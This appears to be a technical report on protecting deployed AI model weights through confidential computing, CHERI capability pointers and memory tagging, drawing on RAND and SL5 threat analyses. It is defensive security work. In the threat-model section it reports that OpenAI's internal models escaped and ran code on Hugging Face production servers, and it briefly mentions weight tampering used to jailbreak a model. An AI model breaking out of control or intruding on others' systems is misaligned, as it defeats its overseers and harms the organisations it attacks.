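# Memory-Safe Hardware, Capability Pointers and Confidential Computing as Protection for Deployed Model Weights

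## Where model weights sit when a model is served, and who might take or alter them

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a small program that combines them with a user's input. Setting the weights through training is very expensive. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and retrain it for other purposes, so many companies that sell access to a model keep its weights private.

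Four kinds of hardware could make model weights easier to protect. Memory-safe hardware confines a program to memory that belongs to it. Capability pointers take this further. They are memory addresses to which the processor attaches bounds and permissions that software cannot forge. Confidential computing runs a program inside an enclave, a part of the machine that even the operating system and the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Finally, some designers have worked on chips that only run trained models and that keep the weights secret from the chip's owner.

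Ordinary encryption is not enough because the weights must be decrypted before the processor can compute with them. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for models of this size and speed. A readable copy of the weights therefore has to exist somewhere for a long time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this with training, where the weights change continually and stay within a few closely managed clusters. Once a model is in service, its weights are fixed, copied across many machines, often rented ones, and held in memory while the model answers millions of requests.

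### From storage to the GPU

The weights are first stored as an encrypted file, often in cloud storage. A separate key management service holds the key and releases it only to approved requesters. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the requester is an enclave, which must first send signed evidence of the software it is running (attestation). The service then returns the key in a form that only this enclave can open. On a server without an enclave, any program with the right account credentials can request the key.

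The machine decrypts the weights in server memory, the ordinary memory attached to its central processor. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* notes that the usual protections for stored and transmitted data no longer apply at this point. On an unprotected machine, the operating system and anyone who controls it can now read the weights.

The weights move from server memory to the GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, usually over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices attached to it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that without protection the weights are plaintext both on this link and in server memory. Nearly all the evidence concerns GPUs from NVIDIA, which has about 92% of the accelerator market by Jain and colleagues' figure.

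The weights are then held in the GPU's own memory. Software loads them once, when the service starts, and reads them for every piece of text the model produces, without changing them. They have to be readable there even on protected machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, states that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory for the GPU to process them.

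Serving a large model means moving its weights onto several GPUs, so one well-defended processor is not enough. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), which is within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic give for the largest models, fills 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. No single GPU holds that much, so the operator splits the weights, for example across eight GPUs in one server at 125 gigabytes each. NVIDIA's B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory by Asad and Grunseid's measurement, which leaves 58 gigabytes for everything else the GPU must hold in memory. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so eight of them hold only 640 gigabytes and the model needs a second server.

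Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second over PCIe with encryption switched on. At that rate, each GPU's share of the weights takes around 13 seconds to load. An attacker tapping the PCIe link has to capture the weights during those seconds or wait for a restart, while one who can read GPU memory can copy them at any time while they are loaded.

Once a model is split across GPUs, they must exchange data constantly. Within a server or rack they use NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and between racks they use networks that let one machine read and write another's memory directly. Most of the traffic during service is intermediate results rather than weights, but a link that gives one GPU access to another's memory can also give it access to the weights stored there. Jain and colleagues count a neighbouring GPU that belongs to someone else as a separate attacker.

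Protection for these links has arrived in stages. In NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that in an eight-GPU server of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVLink traffic stays unencrypted even in the protected mode. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. For the generation after that, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain spanning 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links among them. A model spread over several racks still extends beyond that domain.

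Splitting the weights across eight GPUs hinders theft more than sabotage. An attacker who reads one GPU's memory gets only an eighth of the weights, but altering that eighth may be enough to sabotage the model.

### Who decides which memory a program can reach

Each program uses its own private set of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses by looking them up in page tables. The same virtual address can therefore refer to different physical locations in two programs. This translation keeps the programs' memory separate, so anyone who can rewrite the page tables can read anything in memory.

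Cloud companies add another layer of software, the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. The hypervisor keeps its own translation tables beneath those of the virtual machines, so on ordinary hardware it can read all of their memory.

GPUs also use page tables to keep processes separate. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU driver, a privileged program on the central processor, allocates GPU memory and builds a set of page tables for each process. These tables protect the weights, but both are stored in GPU memory, where a fault can damage either.

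A GPU or network card can also read and write server memory directly, without going through the central processor. The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts devices' access to memory, as page tables do for programs. It limits a GPU to the memory of the virtual machine it belongs to, plus any other addresses the hypervisor has configured. This protects well against a misbehaving device, but it does not protect against a misbehaving hypervisor, because the hypervisor configures the IOMMU.

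### Three kinds of memory

How easily a person can get at the data physically depends on where the memory chips are.

DDR5, the current standard for server memory, comes on modules that slot into the main board. Data travel between the modules and the processor over exposed wiring. Anyone who can open the case can pull out a module and fit between it and its socket an interposer, a small board that reads or disturbs the traffic.

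GDDR6 is graphics memory soldered onto the card around the GPU. NVIDIA's A4000 to A6000 cards use it. *GPUThor* (2026), a study of attacks on such memory, describes the cards as popular in workstations and in the cloud.

Large datacentre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits inside the same sealed package as the GPU. NVIDIA describes the H100 as having the processor and 80 gigabytes of HBM on one package. The memory has no socket, so an attacker would have to cut into the package to reach the wires, which Gu and colleagues describe as technically hard and very likely to destroy the chip.

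Protection of the weights in HBM depends heavily on that difficulty, because the contents of HBM are probably not encrypted. Published accounts agree that the H100 does not encrypt HBM, but they conflict on Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, reports that the B100 encrypts HBM, although it did not test one. Jain and colleagues, writing later, state that Hopper and Blackwell control who may read HBM but leave the data there in plaintext, because the GPU reads the weights so often that encrypting them would slow it too much. It is safer to assume that they are right. For the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose video memory is outside the GPU package, however, NVIDIA's release notes list encryption of the traffic between the GPU and that memory.

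CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a machine whose processor uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory, instead of DDR5 and connects to the GPUs through a version of NVLink. Findings about DDR5 modules or PCIe may not apply to such a machine and need checking first.

### Theft, tampering and replay

Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the place where they are meant to stay. Tampering means changing the weights, or the code that runs them, without authorization. Tampering gets less attention, but Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attackers altered weights in GPU memory to ruin a model's accuracy or to jailbreak a language model (get it past its safety restrictions).

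Theft and alteration of weights call for different guarantees. Confidentiality means an attacker cannot read the data. Integrity means an attacker cannot change the data unnoticed. Freshness means a reader always gets the latest value written, not an older value that was once valid.

Encryption alone keeps a message secret but does not stop an attacker from altering it, and the receiver may decrypt the altered message into nonsense without noticing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how NVIDIA deals with this on the link between processor and GPU. The sender attaches a tag computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. The tag does not catch a replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and resends it, because the old tag is still correct. Both ends therefore also keep a count of messages and mix it into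 the encryption, so a repeated message fails because its count is wrong.

Many writers, including Asad and Grunseid, treat protection against replay as a part of integrity. The two are better kept separate, because a system can detect altered data and still accept stale data. Freshness matters little for the weights themselves, since they don't change while in service. But page tables, keys and the enclave's other working data do change, and an attacker who can return them to an earlier state may not need to touch the weights.

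None of these protections can keep a model running if its operator cuts the power, and Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

### The attackers

A *remote intruder* starts with no rights on the machine and gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password. The intruder can be an AI model. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The models ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026).

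*Another tenant* is a paying customer of the same cloud. Two customers may take turns on one of the smaller GDDR6 GPUs, which is the setting *GPUThor* assumes. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models are less exposed to this, since they usually need whole machines to themselves. For those models, the other tenant is on a neighboring machine that shares the management network or NVLink fabric.

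A *malicious administrator* works for the company that runs the machines, or has taken over the account of someone who does. This person controls the hypervisor. Servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets staff operate the whole machine remotely. An attacker may also have a much easier route, which memory protection does not block. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker with a developer's cloud administrator account who finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds their own name to the key service's policy, and decrypts the file.

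A *technician with physical access* can open the server's case. NVIDIA's white paper lists interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory among the basic physical attacks that its protected mode should withstand, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. How well the mode protects weights from a technician depends largely on which attacks count as sophisticated and on whether the equipment for them stays expensive.

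A *state* can do all of this and more at once. It can recruit an employee, tamper with the hardware before delivery, or steal the encrypted file and keep it until the key leaks or the cipher breaks. The research institute RAND has defined five security levels for weights, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to protect against attackers of this class.

Attackers can start in one of these positions and move to another. A remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor is effectively a malicious administrator. Designers of confidential computing therefore assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave.

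The four kinds of hardware answer to different people on this list:

- Memory safety is a defence against the remote intruder, and the tenant, who gets in by exploiting a memory bug.
- Capabilities work against the same two, and can also confine an intruder who has already taken over one part of a program.
- Enclaves are for the administrator and for anyone who has gained an administrator's powers, with some protection against the technician.
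- Chips that keep models secret are meant for the case where the attacker has the device in hand, whether as a technician or as its owner.

No item on the list is a match for a state by itself.

### Copying a model without its weights

None of this hardware prevents distillation, in which a rival obtains much of what a model can do by asking it a great many questions, collecting the answers and training a new model to imitate them. Distillation is cheaper if the rival also has material that shows how the model reached its answers, such as reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction that let researchers at Xint move reasoning traces from one model to another, though the flaw exposed no weights.

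Even a perfect enclave would not prevent a rival from distilling the model by training another on its answers, because customers must receive those answers. The rival would get an imitation with different weights and gaps where its questions did not cover the original's abilities, whereas a thief who takes the weights has the original model.

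## What expert threat analyses ask of hardware

Very few thefts of leading AI models are publicly known. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies only one leak, or arguably two. Advice on protecting weights therefore rests mostly on what security specialists think attackers can do. The RAND study introduced the five security levels that later documents use. It covers only theft, not tampering.

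### Five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, according to its report's methods chapter. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others included government security officials, people from the security industry and independent AI experts. With their help, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are separate ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for real uses that are not public.

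The authors also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", and defined each security level as the protection that would probably stop the matching class:

- SL1 stops amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random.
- SL2 stops professional hackers who make a moderate effort.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year.
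- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally places a defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks, though further rounds of consultation also shaped the levels. Eight vectors score 1 for every class below the intelligence agencies.

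RAND first requires confidential computing at SL4, and SL5 requires it too because each level includes everything below it. RAND adds "when available" because the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. The enclave must resist physical attack, which GPU enclaves of the time did not do, according to RAND. The enclave must also generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It may run only signed code that has been audited in advance and outputs nothing except the model's answers.

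For production use at SL5, RAND proposes a device that it had never seen built. The device would hold a whole model in tamper-resistant hardware, much as certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, store their most important keys. It would answer queries and allow limited further training, but its hardware would prevent it from ever outputting the weights. This is close to the purpose-built inference chip. RAND left basic questions open, such as whether and how one device could pass the weights to another.

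Even at these levels, an enclave is one defence among several. RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5 ("independent" meaning that each should hold even if all the others fail). One SL4 measure, which doesn't involve enclaves, uses hardware to limit the data leaving the protected area to a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5% a year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, so a thief would need 20 years to get the whole file out. RAND advises a wide safety margin because a thief could make do with weights rounded to 4 bits each. If the model stores one byte per weight, rounding alone would cut the time to 10 years.

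### How many of the 38 vectors hardware can reach

RAND gives no count of the vectors that hardware could block. Sorting its list against the four kinds of protection puts 17 of the 38 within reach of at least one of them, on a generous reading:

| Category of attack | Vectors | Within reach | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 4 | Memory safety and capabilities, where the flaw is a memory bug |
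| Compromising credentials | 4 | 1 | Enclaves, against an intruder who has gained an administrator's powers |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 1 | Memory safety, for bugs in the access-control software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | Nothing |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 3 | Memory safety for bugs in machine-learning software; capabilities to confine hostile code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 2 | Encrypted links against wiretaps; chip design against side channels |
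| Physical access | 7 | 4 | Enclaves and secret-keeping chips, once the attacker has the machine |
| Supply chain | 3 | 2 | Capabilities for third-party code; enclaves against vendors with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | Nothing |

This count includes every attack vector that hardware would help against, even if only in some cases. For example, only some software flaws are memory bugs, and an enclave without physical protection may not withstand burglars who steal the server. A stricter standard would give a lower count.

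The other 21 vectors include phishing, guessed passwords, badly configured storage, a forgotten second copy of the weights, and distillation. They also include all five methods RAND lists for attacking through people, such as bribery, extortion and placing a spy on the staff. In most of these cases the attacker uses access the system grants to somebody, so hardware that enforces the access rules will let the attacker in.

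Hardware can still change which insiders are worth bribing. A technician at a cloud company cannot read weights inside a working enclave, so an attacker has to bribe someone who can change the enclave's code or decide who gets its keys. That group is probably much smaller and easier to watch.

Attackers use some vectors daily and others hardly ever, and one open route may be enough to steal the weights, so the count doesn't mean that hardware could remove 17/38 of the risk. RAND similarly warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another.

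### Risks that come with the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 and describe how to build a service around an enclave. They make the usual assumption that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, and add that the model's owner, the customer and the cloud provider each treat the other two as possible attackers.

The goal is more modest than these assumptions suggest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take it from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that wants to make attacks through control of the machine no longer "economically or logically viable". Hardware can meet this goal even if such attacks remain possible, as long as they cost too much. It is doubtful that this would satisfy a developer who fears a state, since a state may accept costs that no business would.

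Several of their design principles aim to keep the program inside the enclave small and open to inspection:

- The program should only load a model and run it. It must contain no secrets of its own, because the program file is not encrypted and anyone who has it can take it apart.
- It should include as little third-party code as possible.
- Everyone who relies on it should be able to read its source code and check that the running program matches. One method is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and gets an identical file.

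Threat analyses also discuss where to put the key management service. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient option but is exposed to hijacked administrator accounts. Running the service inside the enclave avoids this, and RAND's conditions effectively require it at SL4 and above. However, this is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage for keys.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into *systemic risks*, which come with the components, and *introduced risks*, which come from how the operator designs, builds and runs the system. Systemic risks include flaws in processor or GPU isolation, hardware altered before delivery, and broken ciphers. The operator can install patches quickly and, at SL5, employ experts to look for unknown flaws, but otherwise has to trust the manufacturers.

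They list four systemic risks and thirteen introduced ones. These counts don't measure likelihood, but they suggest how much an operator can get wrong even when the hardware is sound. An operator might leave the enclave in debug mode, which lets an attacker inspect it while it runs. An intruder on the build machine might insert hostile code into the program before anyone measures it. An operator might also retire an enclave because of a security flaw but forget to revoke its access to the keys. An attacker could then start the old version, exploit the flaw and have the key service decrypt the weights.

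Memory safety is well suited to addressing one of the introduced risks. If the program has a bug in the code that reads incoming data, an attacker may be able to run code inside the enclave, where the weights are in plaintext. The enclave's isolation does not protect against this. Attestation may not reveal the attack, because the enclave started with the approved program.

### What the SL5 draft requires of chips

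Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between GPUs out of scope. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) include those links in a much fuller set of hardware requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version of the standard, dated March 2026 and posted in May, covers only measures that take years to prepare. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's work, the standard aims to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy.

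They make five demands of AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run the models:

- **A root of trust in the chip.** The manufacturer embeds an identity key in each accelerator, which uses it to prove what it is and which firmware it runs. Accelerators check one another in this way before exchanging data, without relying on the host, the server they are plugged into.
- **Memory isolation that the accelerator controls.** The accelerator itself decides which parts of its memory the host may reach, and no privilege on the host can override it.
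- **Encrypted links.** Accelerators encrypt everything they send one another. An accelerator must also shut the host out of its memory before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting its results before it lets the host back in.
- **Tamper protection.** This has to cover the computing cores and memory, where the data are in plaintext, as well as the part that stores the keys. A chip that detects tampering might erase its contents.
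- **Execution integrity.** The accelerator runs only signed code, down to the small programs that carry out single operations.

Signatures alone do not meet the last requirement, because an attacker who controls the host could run approved, individually harmless operations in an order that moves the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and state that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They see promise in two remedies. The first is for firmware to check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. The second is for the developer to fuse many operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of these leaks data. This needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software harder to write.

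Expert analyses find other gaps in chips on sale. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on an enclave in the server's main processor, so the GPU does not control them. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose a GPU that has no flaw of its own. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, so RAND's 2024 objection still applies. Blackwell comes closer to what the analyses ask for on encrypted links, because it encrypts NVLink traffic.

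The timetable looks tight. Thiergart and colleagues write that hardware security features take years to develop and that it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The earlier of their two target years is little more than a year away.

The draft also addresses only part of the problem of protecting deployed weights. It describes a network with no internet connection, for a developer that uses its strongest models internally, mainly to automate AI research. The design does not cover a model that serves paying customers online. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

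Thiergart and colleagues use a physical cap on outgoing data, much like RAND's, as the last line of defence, rather than the accelerator. The cap should hold even if every other measure fails, but it works only while the model is far larger than the output that has to leave.

### Where confidential computing ranks

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to weigh confidential computing against other work in the field. They drew up a list of candidate priorities from interviews with senior specialists, and 14 people from industry, government and civil society then scored each one at a workshop. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out.

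Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, based on the experts' average rating. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first, followed by sharing information about incidents and setting rules for what AI agents may do. A tamper-proof module for storing weights, similar to RAND's proposed device, ranked eighth.

Neither is among the ten most cost-effective priorities, the first of which is a shared library of security guidance. The cost-effectiveness score weighs importance against the effort required and the work already under way. Confidential computing could therefore have missed the list because it is difficult, or because chipmakers and cloud companies are already working on it.

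### No request for memory-safe hardware

Capability hardware and memory-safe hardware do not appear by name in RAND's five levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design principles, the SL5 draft's five requirements for accelerators, or either of the 2026 top-ten lists. The closest match is at SL1, where RAND asks for processors with "anti-exploitation features" that mitigate some memory bugs. RAND treats these features as already present in every modern processor.

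The experts take software flaws seriously but prefer to deal with them by other means. RAND wants as little code as possible near the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues want only tested and signed code there. Gekker and colleagues rank research on getting AI to write more secure code fifth in importance.

This is weak evidence against memory-safe hardware, because RAND deliberately left out measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. That rule would exclude most prototypes regardless of merit. Still, developers who follow these documents exactly will have no reason to ask chipmakers for memory-safe hardware.

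### What expert judgement can establish

Experts are good at identifying the routes an attacker might take. RAND cites real cases for most of the attack vectors it lists, and the list gives developers good reason to doubt that encrypted memory solves the whole problem. From its interviews with specialists, RAND reports overwhelming agreement on only two subjects: confidential computing and sound basic security infrastructure.

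The four documents did not reach that agreement fully independently. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's study and the 2026 agenda. Lahav also co-founded Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which wrote the enclave design paper with Anthropic. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments include two Irregular staff. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from several of their recommendations. Their examples include red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system as a test) and auditing, but not confidential computing.

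The experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers, against whom confidential computing becomes relevant. Some told RAND that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They were divided over the cap on outgoing data, which the SL5 draft relies on heavily. Some thought it extremely useful, and others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

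RAND found that experts agreed more on which measures belong at each security level than on which measures contribute most to security. Its feasibility scores cannot resolve that disagreement, because they are rough centres of opinion rather than calculated averages, and most of them describe attacks on an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. RAND assumes a stronger defence is present only when the attack consists of defeating it, as in breaking into tamper-resistant hardware. For most attack vectors, therefore, the experts did not estimate how much harder theft becomes once the weights are inside an enclave.

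## Capability pointers and memory tagging on processors

The expert documents don't cover memory-safe hardware, but memory bugs make up a large share of the software flaws that attackers exploit. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) cites industry reports that put them at around 70% of critical security bugs. 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* traces the figure to data from Microsoft and Google.

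This figure is a share of flaws, not of attacks. The chip company SCI Semiconductor says memory flaws are behind roughly 70% of cyberattacks, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). The figures for flaws don't support that much stronger claim, because attackers can also get in without a memory flaw, for example by using a stolen password.

Most of these bugs occur in programs written in C and C++, where a pointer is just a number giving a memory address. A program can add to that number and reach memory it should not access. In a *buffer overflow*, the program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. In a *use-after-free*, it keeps using a pointer to a block it has already freed, which may now hold other data. On an inference server, either bug could let a remote intruder read the key that decrypts the weights, or run code with all the serving program's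 privileges.

### Inside a capability

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces these bare numbers with capabilities. It is a set of additions that chip designers can make to an existing type of processor, such as Arm or RISC-V. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started the project in 2010, according to Watson (2024), one of its leaders.

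On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus one bit stored elsewhere. Watson, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide*, describe its parts:

- **Address** (64 bits). This is the place the pointer currently points to, as in an ordinary pointer.
- **Bounds.** These are the lowest and highest addresses the holder may use. Two more full addresses would not fit, so CHERI compresses the bounds with a scheme like scientific notation. Small objects get exact bounds. Large ones have to start and end on rounder addresses, with padding to keep other objects out of the gap.
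- **Permissions.** These state whether the holder may read, write or execute what is there, and whether it may load or store other capabilities.
- **Object type.** This can mark a capability as sealed. Code can store a sealed capability and pass it on, but cannot use or change it.
- **Validity tag** (1 bit). The tag shows that the other 128 bits are a genuine capability. It has no address of its own, so a program cannot write to it as it writes to ordinary memory.

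Two rules make capabilities unforgeable. Every valid capability must come from another valid one, and the new one can never have wider bounds or more permissions than the old. When the machine starts, the firmware receives capabilities to all of memory. It passes narrower ones to the operating system, which passes still narrower ones to each program. If anything writes ordinary data over even part of a stored capability, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working, so an attacker who can write arbitrary bytes to memory still can't turn them into a valid capability.

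Researchers have produced a machine-checked proof that the instruction-set specification of Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, preserves its key security properties whatever code runs. The proof does not rule out mistakes in the chip's circuits or in the software that assigns capabilities.

### A 16-byte buffer and a terabyte of weights

Suppose a serving program keeps a user's session label in a 16-byte buffer at addresses 4096 to 4111. It gives the request parser only one capability, which covers only that buffer. A malformed request then makes the parser try to read a 17th byte, at address 4112.

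On an ordinary processor the read succeeds and returns whatever is there, which might be the first byte of a decryption key. A CHERI processor compares 4112 with the upper bound and traps, meaning that it halts the instruction and hands control to the operating system. The parser cannot widen its own bounds. If the attacker overwrites the capability with a number of their choice, the tag clears and the next use traps as well. Chisnall, in *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI*, goes through a similar case with a 14-byte buffer. The source code stays the same, and the compiler adds one instruction, which sets the bounds. (Chisnall worked on CHERI for years and co-founded SCI Semiconductor, which sells CHERI chips.)

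If an administrator runs an approved backup tool that holds a capability to read all of the weights, every read is within bounds and every tag is valid. The processor therefore allows the whole copy, whether the administrator is making a backup or stealing the model.

Freed memory is harder to protect, because copies of a pointer may be anywhere in memory. CHERI uses the tags to find them. The memory allocator puts a freed block in quarantine, a sweep through memory invalidates every capability that still points to it, and only then can the program reuse the block. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system adapted for CHERI, does this for ordinary programs but not yet for its own kernel, the privileged core of the system. According to Watson and colleagues' guide, CHERI Linux protects only pointers and bounds. The lack of protection for freed memory matters for AI servers, which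 mostly run Linux.

### Compartments

Code on a CHERI machine can access only the memory its capabilities point to, directly or through further capabilities stored in that memory. A part of a program that starts with its own set of capabilities is called a compartment, and it is therefore isolated from other compartments except for what they deliberately share.

Chisnall describes how this works in CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft started for microcontrollers (small processors embedded in devices). Suppose compartment A calls a function in compartment B and passes it one object. The switcher, a trusted routine of about 350 instructions, unseals the capability to B's code, clears any registers the call does not need, and hides the part of working memory A was using. B can then reach its own data, the object, and anything the object points to.

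An inference server could put its image decoder in a compartment of this kind. An attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious image would get that image and the decoder's own data, but no capability to the weights or their key. Another compartment still has to hold the weights while it copies them to the GPU, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice to keep enclave code small applies to that compartment too.

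Compartments also make a system easier to audit. On CHERIoT, the tool that assembles the program records every capability that a compartment receives from outside. An auditor can search that record for every compartment that may open a network connection, without reading all the source code. To protect weights, the auditor would search for compartments that can reach both the weights and the network, because a thief needs both. This tooling exists for microcontrollers. Compartments are less mature on large systems, where *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) described fine-grained compartments as early work.

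Capabilities do not encrypt memory, so they do not protect against an interposer. They also apply only on the processor that checks them, and on GPUs they exist only in research prototypes. On the server's main processor, CHERI would be most useful for protecting the serving program, the operating system and the GPU driver. The GPUBreach attack used memory bugs in the GPU driver.

### How many flaws CHERI would stop

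The main evidence is a retrospective study by Microsoft's security response centre, described by Grisenthwaite (2022) of Arm. The analysts took all of Microsoft's critical memory-safety vulnerabilities from 2019 and considered how each would have behaved on a CHERI machine. They counted a flaw as mitigated if Microsoft would not have needed to issue a security update for it.

An encyclopaedia entry, *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions*, reports that CHERI stops over 70% of memory-safety issues, but this figure is second-hand and should be treated as approximate. If memory bugs make up 70% of serious flaws and CHERI stops 70% of those bugs, it stops about half of all serious flaws (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Chisnall's talk claims that CHERI makes 70% of all security vulnerabilities non-exploitable, which would require it to stop every memory bug.

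Even half would be a lot for one hardware change. But the study only assessed old flaws on paper, and those flaws were found by people attacking ordinary machines. Attackers facing CHERI would look for other kinds of flaw. A mitigated flaw also usually crashes the program instead of giving the attacker control, so an attacker may still be able to take the service down.

### What Morello cost to use

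Arm shipped the Morello research board in 2022. It has four cores running at 2.5 GHz, based on Arm's Neoverse N1 server design, and takes up to 64 GiB of memory. Capability support added less than 6% to the area of the core clusters.

Moving software to capability hardware has been relatively easy. Watson and colleagues estimate that more than 70 organisations together adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code, including an operating system and a full desktop. The encyclopaedia entry cites a Cambridge study of six million lines of C and C++ in which about 1,560 lines (0.026%) needed changes. Memory allocators and programs that generate machine code while they run need more work. Many AI frameworks generate code this way, so they may be harder to move than the average program.

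The slowdown is more complicated, because Arm had only 12 months to add capabilities to an existing processor. The Cambridge and Arm researchers measured it with SPECint 2006, a standard set of test programs, and then removed weaknesses in the prototype one at a time. The first four figures below are from *Initial results*, and the last is Watson and colleagues' estimate.

| Version of the design | Average slowdown |
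|---|---|
| As shipped, full protection | 28.0% |
| Software workaround for poor branch prediction, with reduced protection | 15.0% |
| The same, with a costly exception check fixed | 7.4% |
| The same, with larger queues for writing to memory | 5.7% |
| Model of a well-optimised future chip | 2.2–3.2% |

Watson and colleagues' headline overhead for the shipped design is 15.17%, but this too depends on the workaround, which gives up some protection. Morello buyers who want full protection should expect an overhead closer to 28%. The 2–3% figure is a reasonable target for a future product, but nobody has built that chip. Results from a newer open-source design give some support for low overhead. Woodruff (2026), in *CVA6 CHERI Performance*, reports 1.02 instructions per clock cycle with CHERI, about 6% fewer than the 1.09 without it.

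Most of the remaining overhead comes from the larger pointers. A 64-byte line of cache, the fast memory next to the processor, holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, so programs that use many pointers slow down the most. Sun and colleagues ran 20 programs on Morello and found that the increase in run time ranged from negligible to 65%.

Sun and colleagues also tested one of those programs, llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary processors. Running a model with 7 billion parameters, llama.cpp had the lowest ratio of memory instructions to arithmetic of any program they tested. A program can reach the weights, which are stored as long rows of numbers, through a handful of pointers, so doubling the size of those pointers should add very little overhead. Protecting inference this way probably adds less overhead than protecting most other programs.

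### Memory tagging

Memory tagging provides less certain protection than capability pointers but requires smaller changes to the hardware. The best-known version is Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), published in 2019. MTE gives each 16-byte piece of memory a 4-bit label and stores a matching label in unused address bits of each pointer. The processor compares the two at every access. When the program frees a block and reuses it, the allocator changes the label, so old pointers no longer match.

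A 4-bit tag allows 16 labels. The allocator can give neighbouring blocks different labels, so a program that runs just past the end of a block is always caught. But if a bug lets an attacker reach a distant block with a random label, the labels match by chance 1 time in 16. With a fresh random label at each attempt, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 11 attempts (1 − (15/16)¹¹ ≈ 0.51). Each failure normally crashes the program and leaves a record, which is a strong deterrent on a phone whose owner may notice, but a weaker one on a server that restarts its software automatically, unless somebody is watching for the crashes.

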